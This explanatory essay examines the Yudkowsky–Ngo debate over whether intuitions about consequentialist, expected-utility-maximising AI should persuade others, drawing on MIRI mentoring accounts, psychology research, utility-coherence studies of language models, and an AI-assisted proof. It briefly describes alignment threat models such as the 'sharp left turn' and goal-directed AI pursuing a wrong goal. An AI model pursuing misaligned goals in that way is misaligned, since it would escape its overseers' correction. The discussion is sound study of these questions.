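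Yudkowsky took it as a bad sign that nobody else had written the list, though he allowed that someone might have had the knowledge but been unable to put it into words. Readers suggested other explanations. One of the list's main ideas is that the first group to build a powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. A reader said he had thought this was obviously worth considering, but had kept quiet because he was afraid of giving bad people ideas and assumed that better researchers were working on it in private. Another pointed out that many researchers expect AI to develop gradually, with plenty of warning, and so don't think everything depends on one decisive act.

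Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, rejected the test itself in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thought Yudkowsky's list mostly collected points that people had already made, and that other researchers had reasonably spent their time on something else. He said his centre's earlier report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know described at least ten difficulties as serious as Yudkowsky's technical ones, about half of them not on Yudkowsky's list. If Christiano is right, other people were already noticing such difficulties unprompted, but they noticed different ones.

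### A year with Soares

The longest attempt at teaching in person began a few months later. Vivek Hebbar, an alignment researcher, had written a set of open-ended problems that also served as application questions for working with him and Soares. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* praised the problems for getting people to focus on the core of the subject and notice their own confusions. A member of Hebbar's team who had helped with the problems replied that most people would need to know more before choosing them over Ngo's.

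From September 2022, Hebbar, Thomas Kwa and Peter Barnett worked at MIRI with Soares as an occasional mentor, and three others joined them later. They talked to Soares for about four hours a day, one week in every six. They first studied what Soares calls the sharp left turn, in which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment doesn't. They later tried to understand idealised forms of consequentialist thinking, so they were seeking much the same insight that Yudkowsky had wanted to give Ngo.

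*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) contains Kwa's account of the year and replies from three of his teammates. Kwa was disappointed with what the team produced. They would take up a problem, find after days or months that it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it. He felt they learned very little from these failures. He thought people learn a skill best on problems they can solve at least half the time, and that these were much too hard.

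He also found Soares hard to learn from. Soares would state things that were far from obvious as if they were obvious. He got visibly upset when he thought a student had misunderstood, so students learned to keep their disagreements to themselves. Soares also didn't share most of his detailed models, because he feared they would help people build more powerful AI. He later explained that he had been reluctant from the start to spend much time on mentoring, and that he and Hebbar had settled for occasional attention.

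Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, had a much better time. He said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life, although the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. One of his examples shows what a successful homework exercise might look like:

1. He wanted a simple model of an agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing what its goal meant.
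2. He built one around a Bayes net, a diagram of how the probabilities of different things depend on each other. This let the agent replace part of its picture with a more detailed one and leave the goal more or less alone.
3. Barnett noticed that the agent couldn't plan to go and gather evidence.
4. When they tried to fix this, they found that the agent would have to model its own future planning, which was much harder.

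This gave Gillen a new respect for earlier research on agents that reason about themselves, because he had unintentionally run into the problem that motivated it. He said problems usually felt small and easy to patch until he made a tiny, very concrete version and tried to patch it. This is the best support in the account for Yudkowsky's belief that people have to work through cases. But a colleague pointed out the flaw to Gillen, and he had come up with the problem himself.

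Barnett's view was between the other two. He thought he had become much better at thinking about alignment, and that nobody could get Soares's picture of it just from reading MIRI's publications. He could now imagine how Soares would assess a proposal and explain why it would fail, but he was still working out what he himself believed. Kwa also said that Soares's essay on the sharp left turn, which had seemed vague and confusing, now seemed perfectly natural to him, but he put the chance that it was basically true at less than 80%.

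By the students' own reports, months of close work taught them a way of seeing the problem but didn't bring full agreement. The students had chosen to work with Soares and there was no comparison group, so nobody can say how much they would have learned in a year of other research. Barnett also concluded that someone who is right about alignment should generally be able to convince others in the field by talking to them, which Yudkowsky would probably dispute.

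### What psychologists have found about learning patterns

Psychologists have studied how people come to recognise the same structure in different settings, though not with concepts from alignment. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak used a puzzle in which a doctor has to destroy a tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to kill it will also kill the healthy tissue on the way. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About one person in ten thinks of this unaided. Some people first read about a general who captures a fortress by sending parts of his army along different roads. About 30% of them then solved the puzzle on their own, and about 75% did when the experimenters told them to use the story.

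In *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983), Gick and Holyoak gave some people two stories with this structure and had them describe how the stories were alike. Before any hint, 45% of them found the solution, compared with 21% of people who had read one such story and an unrelated one. This fits Yudkowsky's account of needing another case before the idea of optimisation made sense. Stating the principle outright also helped people who had read two stories, but not people who had read only one. So Yudkowsky was right that stating a principle often fails on its own, but it can work well once the learner has cases to connect it to.

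In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Michelene Chi, Paul Feltovich and Robert Glaser studied what people notice in a problem once they have the skill to solve it. They asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates who had just taken a mechanics course to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to put problems about springs together and problems about ramps together. The doctoral students grouped problems by the law needed to solve them, so a spring problem and a ramp problem could both go under conservation of energy.

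This is good evidence for the first part of Yudkowsky's claim, that experts recognise patterns where beginners see unrelated cases. It is weaker evidence about how they learned to do this. The doctoral students had solved more problems, but they had also heard more lectures and read more books, and they may have been better at physics to begin with.

The evidence gives less support to the idea that learners must solve the problems themselves. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985), John Sweller and Graham Cooper had some school students solve a series of algebra problems, while others alternated between studying a written solution and solving a similar problem. In one experiment the second group finished the practice in about a sixth of the time, and afterwards they solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. They did no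 better on problems with a different structure, which matters here because Yudkowsky wants people to recognise consequentialism in unfamiliar forms. Later studies found that worked examples help beginners most, and that more experienced learners can do better by solving problems on their own.

Beginners might therefore learn coherence better if a teacher showed them two solved money pumps, one with fruit and one with bets, and asked what the two have in common, than if they had to find a few dozen alone. None of these studies provides evidence about Yudkowsky's guess that he needed fewer problems because of a particular mathematical talent.

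These studies also all used problems with known answers. Sweller and Cooper could mark the algebra, and Chi and her colleagues knew which law each problem called for. A teacher of alignment can mark the fruit trades too. But if a student says an agent with incomplete preferences is safe from money pumps, Thornley would probably mark the answer right, while another teacher might tell the student to do more exercises.

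## Whether an intuition that resists explanation should persuade others

Yudkowsky thought that someone who hadn't done the exercises could still move some way towards his view. In their first conversation, on 5 September, Ngo said he could imagine an AI that was far better than people at proving theorems but had no goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that this estimate had a predictable bias, because people prove theorems with the same mental machinery they use to chip stone axes and manipulate each other. He argued that anyone who doesn't know what the machinery is will picture these abilities as more separate than they are, and can work out that they have this bias without knowing anything more about the machinery.

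The argument relies on the rule of probability that what you believe now should equal the average of what you expect to believe later. Suppose Ngo thinks there is a 30% chance that the abilities come as a package, but expects that a full explanation would leave him at either 90% or 10%, with equal likelihood. The average is 50%, so he should already be at 50%. Yudkowsky said he hadn't had much luck with this argument either.

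Ngo answered that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed at once and gave the example of someone who has never heard of eyes and ears, and so assumes that any mind that can see can also hear. Ngo suspected that human goals were another example, since they come from emotions and reward signals that evolution built in, and that a mind without those emotions and signals might be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns.

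An outsider can't tell which way to change their view without some reason to think that the missing knowledge is about a shared structure. Yudkowsky says it is, but the outsider then has to decide how much to trust him.

### What Ngo asked for

In comments after MIRI published the logs, Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky should certainly trust his own intuitions, but asked what other people should believe if they don't have time to acquire them. Ngo couldn't inspect the abstraction in Yudkowsky's head. When Yudkowsky told him something was a prediction of consequentialism, Ngo felt much as he would if George Soros told him something was a prediction of reflexivity, the financier's idea that investors' beliefs about a market change the market itself. Soros might have a real insight, but the idea is loose enough to fit almost any outcome.

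Ngo thought expected utility was well defined in a few artificial settings and might be only an evocative metaphor elsewhere. He compared this, exaggerating deliberately, to applying fluid dynamics to the economy because money flows and markets can be turbulent. A full explanation would have been the best way to tell a crisp concept from a metaphor. Since Yudkowsky couldn't give one, Ngo asked for an advance prediction, meaning one derived from the theory before the result is known.

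Ngo also thought Yudkowsky had made this mistake before. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how far and how fast AI could advance, Yudkowsky had argued largely from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design so that each version is better at making the next. By 2021, systems such as GPT-3 had become much more capable without it. Ngo concluded that Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one very high-level abstraction and was now doing the same with consequentialism.

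When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this on 14 September, Yudkowsky said he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject. He had been describing what happens once AI gets far enough, and he still believed it. But he had been so busy answering Hanson that he overlooked a more boring way for AI to advance, by using far more computing power. Ngo replied that the argument had needed an unstated, false premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that he had learned to state such premises out loud and that he could well be wrong about other things in a similar way.

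This is a substantial concession, because an outsider can accept that an abstraction is sound and still doubt Yudkowsky's judgement about what will happen first. The same debate also gives a reason to trust him. Hanson had expected AI to need separate training for many domains, but GPT-3 generalised even more widely than Yudkowsky had argued it should. Ngo agreed that this favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson.

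### Arithmetic and gravity

When asked for successful predictions, Yudkowsky said that expected utility makes plenty, but they sound like common sense. For example, it predicts that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way round it. He compared it to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. A sceptic will say everybody already knew that, but without evolution, organisms might just as well have wanted to roll down hills.

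Ngo accepted that fitting known facts is some evidence for a theory. But he worried that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already have, and he thought advance predictions were about the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major examples of general optimisation, natural selection and humans, and that anyone who refuses to reason from them will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought that having so few examples made it worse that the theory hadn't predicted anything new about either.

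Later that day Ngo asked what Yudkowsky thought of an essay by Christiano on how quickly AI would take off. Yudkowsky wanted to know whether Ngo had asked what detailed predictions its theories had made. He suspected that people very selectively object to a theory's lack of such predictions. He had a point, but applying the standard evenly would lower confidence in Christiano's theories without raising it in Yudkowsky's.

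In the comments, Yudkowsky said Ngo was treating two kinds of idea as one. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and it led astronomers to Neptune. Probability theory is more like arithmetic, which nobody expects to make such discoveries. During the debate, Ngo had tried to supply a novel prediction of probability theory and offered applications of the central limit theorem, which says roughly that the sum of many independent random quantities follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky thought that by this standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction, which seemed too easy to him. He thought Ngo should ask how anyone knows that a real system comes close to the abstraction.

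Two and two always make four, but two raindrops that run together make one drop, so you have to check that things stay separate before you count them. Similarly, before you apply expected utility to a capable AI, you have to check whether its preferences will meet the conditions of the coherence theorems. Thornley disputes that they will. Ngo said he was stuck on an earlier question, whether expected utility made sense at all outside the special cases that define it.

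On 8 September, Yudkowsky also replied to Ngo's objection that he was deferring too much to one abstraction. He said that someone who hadn't grasped an abstraction might well feel that way about it. He added that Hanson had also kept asking why Yudkowsky trusted his abstractions so much, while Hanson himself trusted worse ones.

Ngo may distrust the abstraction because he hasn't grasped it, but the same could be said of someone who distrusts a bad abstraction for good reasons. The ​claim can't be shown wrong if any objection can be taken as a sign that the objector hasn't understood. It becomes testable if the two sides agree beforehand on what would count as understanding. They could ask a sceptic to predict Yudkowsky's verdict on new cases. If the sceptic does as well as Yudkowsky's close colleagues and still distrusts the abstraction, then a failure to grasp it isn't the reason. Yudkowsky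 asked Ngo for such predictions twice. On 5 September Ngo gave two of Yudkowsky's three reasons for thinking that doing science is harder for an AI than proving theorems. On 8 September he missed the answer about planning systems. Two tries are too few to show whether he had grasped the abstraction, and Kwa's year with Soares suggests that someone can come to find such an idea natural and still doubt it.

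### Bacteria, thermodynamics and Einstein

Wentworth, who shares much of Yudkowsky's feel for these theories, responded to the dispute with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium needs various resources, such as energy and amino acids, and can often turn one into another and back. Wentworth predicted that at any given time one can assign each substance a value such that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products.

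Suppose substance A is worth 5, B is worth 4 and a unit of energy is worth 1. Turning B and a unit of energy into A loses no value, since 5 goes in and 5 comes out. Turning A back into B loses 1, so the cell should suppress that reaction. If it ran both reactions, it would burn energy and end up where it started, like the agent trading oranges for apples. The prediction also covers longer loops with many reactions, where the waste is harder to spot.

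Wentworth had seen no experimental results on this. He expected exceptions, because cells sometimes burn energy to keep a concentration steady or to respond quickly. The alignment researcher Adam Shimi objected that this sounded like a way to save the theory whatever the results. Wentworth answered that when a cell seems to waste energy, biologists should be able to find what the waste is for, and that looking and finding nothing would be strong evidence against expected utility theory.

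This meets Ngo's request better than anything Yudkowsky offered, because a biologist can test it without sharing Wentworth's intuition. But a biologist who had never heard of expected utility would also expect natural selection to remove waste. A successful test would show that the framework is useful for finding waste in cells, but not what gradient descent, the usual method of training AI, does to an AI's goals.

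The commenter dxu thought demanding advance predictions was an attempt at a shortcut. Someone who understands physics well enough sees that energy is conserved because the laws of physics don't change over time, and can no longer imagine a world with those laws in which it isn't. For dxu, a theory can be so well supported in this way that general worries about human bias hardly matter, and a critic has to find the particular step that fails for AI.

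Ngo thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place. People also claim deep theories that link AI to capitalism or to symbolic logic, and nobody can be expected to believe each one until they have found its flaw. The comparison with physics also depends on a derivation that any student can follow, whereas critics reject the derivation of expected utility from coherence. Yudkowsky's beginner applied thermodynamics too narrowly, but it can also be applied too widely. Another commenter in the thread wrote that no engine can be more efficient than a Carnot engine, and somebody had to point out that this holds only for heat engines.

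Shimi wanted Yudkowsky and Wentworth to state the rules that let them see at a glance that a proposal will fail. His model was the work on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly. Researchers have proved that certain families of methods can't settle it, so anyone can reject an attempt that relies only on those methods. If the rules for alignment were as explicit, other people could stress-test them.

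Shimi then tried to extract the intuitions himself. In *Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* (2021), he concluded that what Yudkowsky calls deep knowledge is a highly compressed account of which kinds of hypothesis turn out to be right, and that it is more useful for ruling things out than for making precise predictions. One of Yudkowsky's examples was Einstein, who he says found general relativity largely by thinking about what a law of physics should look like.

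One reader replied that the homework argument still came down to "Trust me". If Einstein had announced his conclusions and said that he couldn't tell anyone what the homework was, the reader argued, people should have believed him only as far as his record justified. Another reader recalled a correction by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that Einstein spent more than a year on a wrong approach and gave it up partly because his calculations didn't fit the orbit of Mercury. Shimi answered that Einstein must already have narrowed the possibilities enormously for a few numbers to be enough. He also proposed testing deep knowledge by finding out which successful theories it is supposed to compress, whether one can rederive them from it, and whether it rules out much when applied to other problems. He admitted that this would be a lot of work. But it would give outsiders something to judge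 besides Yudkowsky's record.

Ngo was still left with the question of whether Yudkowsky found consequentialism more compelling because he understood it better or because he treated abstractions differently.

### When intuition deserves trust

Psychologists have a partial answer to when an outsider should trust an expert who can't explain a judgement. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions without knowing how. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they looked for where their views differed and found that they mostly agreed. Intuition is reliable when the environment is regular enough to contain cues worth learning and the person has had long practice with good feedback. A nurse who senses that a premature baby is getting an infection may meet both conditions, but someone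 who picks stocks probably doesn't. In either case, the expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is reliable.

Money-pump problems meet both conditions, because the rules are fixed and a learner who claims to have found a pump can check by counting the oranges. Judging what a superhuman AI will do doesn't meet them, because nobody has yet seen one and learned whether their judgement was right. Kahneman and Klein also warn that people can be skilled at some parts of their job and not at others, often without noticing the limits of their skill. Yudkowsky could therefore be very good at spotting incoherent trades but no better than Ngo at forecasting AI.

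He might reply that he never claimed to have learned about superhuman AI from experience, and that he is extending a mathematical structure to a new case. In that case, others can judge the extension as an argument, and his intuition gives them no extra reason to accept it.

### The prediction about trained AI

When Ngo pressed him on 14 September, Yudkowsky offered one advance prediction. If people trained a large neural network until it started solving lots of novel problems, he expected that it would, "by default, usually, roughly", give weights to aspects of outcomes and to possible futures, and multiply these weights to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. Ngo answered that he had asked for successful predictions, and in 2021 nobody could check this one. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out the more general argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximises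 expected utility, which has drawn much the same criticism as the coherence theorems.

Researchers have since tested parts of it. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, in both orders. They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the AI prefers x to y is

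Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x averages 1, y averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

Such utilities fitted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability. When asked open-ended questions, they chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

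These results fit Yudkowsky's prediction fairly well, but the method favours it, because a model that has to choose can't express a lack of preference. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) let GPT-4o treat the options as equal, and it often did, so some of the apparent preferences came from the format. Forced choices also hide the gaps that Thornley describes, because an agent with a preferential gap between the egg and the album might pick each half the time, just as an indifferent agent would. Answering questions about outcomes is also very different from dividing resources between plans.

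*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Alexander Hägele, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, seems to point the other way. The researchers gave models the same task many times and split the errors into bias, which is the same on each attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. Incoherence, their term for the share of error due to variance, rose as models reasoned for longer. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks but often equally or less coherent on hard ones. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

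Critics objected that the argument about alignment uses a different sense of coherence, in which an incoherent model makes trades that leave it worse off by its own standards. A model that gives different wrong answers to a chemistry question hasn't done that. The measure is also the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance, and a large one has an error of 0.05, of which 0.03 is variance. Incoherence rises from 25% to 60%, although the large model has less than a third of the small one's variance.

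Still, a system that becomes more erratic the longer it thinks is less reliable than Yudkowsky would expect a consequentialist to be. The two studies are compatible, because a model can give consistent answers about what it prefers and then fail to act on those preferences over a long task. That would support the part of his prediction about weighing outcomes and leave the part about dividing resources between plans unconfirmed. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, and the qualifier "usually, roughly" in his prediction makes it hard to say what result would have counted against him.

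### Proofs and proposals

In 2021 Ngo said he thought an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals about the world. Yudkowsky thought skill at proving theorems would carry over to other abilities more than Ngo supposed, but he agreed that a superhuman theorem-prover without such goals might be much easier to build than other powerful systems. He wasn't sure that a shallow system could prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising huge numbers of patterns, but he told Ngo that his model of intelligence did not rule it out.

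On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until, near the end, Claude was far ahead of him. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

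The proof shows that an AI can do mathematics at this level without a catastrophe, which neither man had denied. They disagreed about whether a system that learned only mathematics would come close to having other, more dangerous abilities, and the proof doesn't test that. Claude also writes software and works as an agent. Yudkowsky would expect to find these abilities together, but Anthropic trained Claude on many kinds of task, so the combination doesn't show that learning one leads to the others. A better test would be to train a system on mathematics alone and measure how quickly it then learned to plan in the world.

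Alpöge and Claude had a checker that could test whether each step was valid. People who judge alignment proposals have no such checker and can at best compare their judgements with each other's. Baig, Joren and Benton measured such agreement in *TASTE* (August 2026), where the task was to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs. They estimated that people match the experts' labels 77% of the time. The best AI model matched 60% of them, and guessing would match 50%. Sarah Wang reran the test that November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

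If the estimate for people is right, those who judge safety research share some sense of what is good, though they would still disagree with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs. They may share it because they have learned to recognize something real, or because they have read the same arguments. A test of whether working through problems makes a difference would compare judges who had done so with judges who had only read the conclusions, using proposals that neither group had seen but whose results were known.
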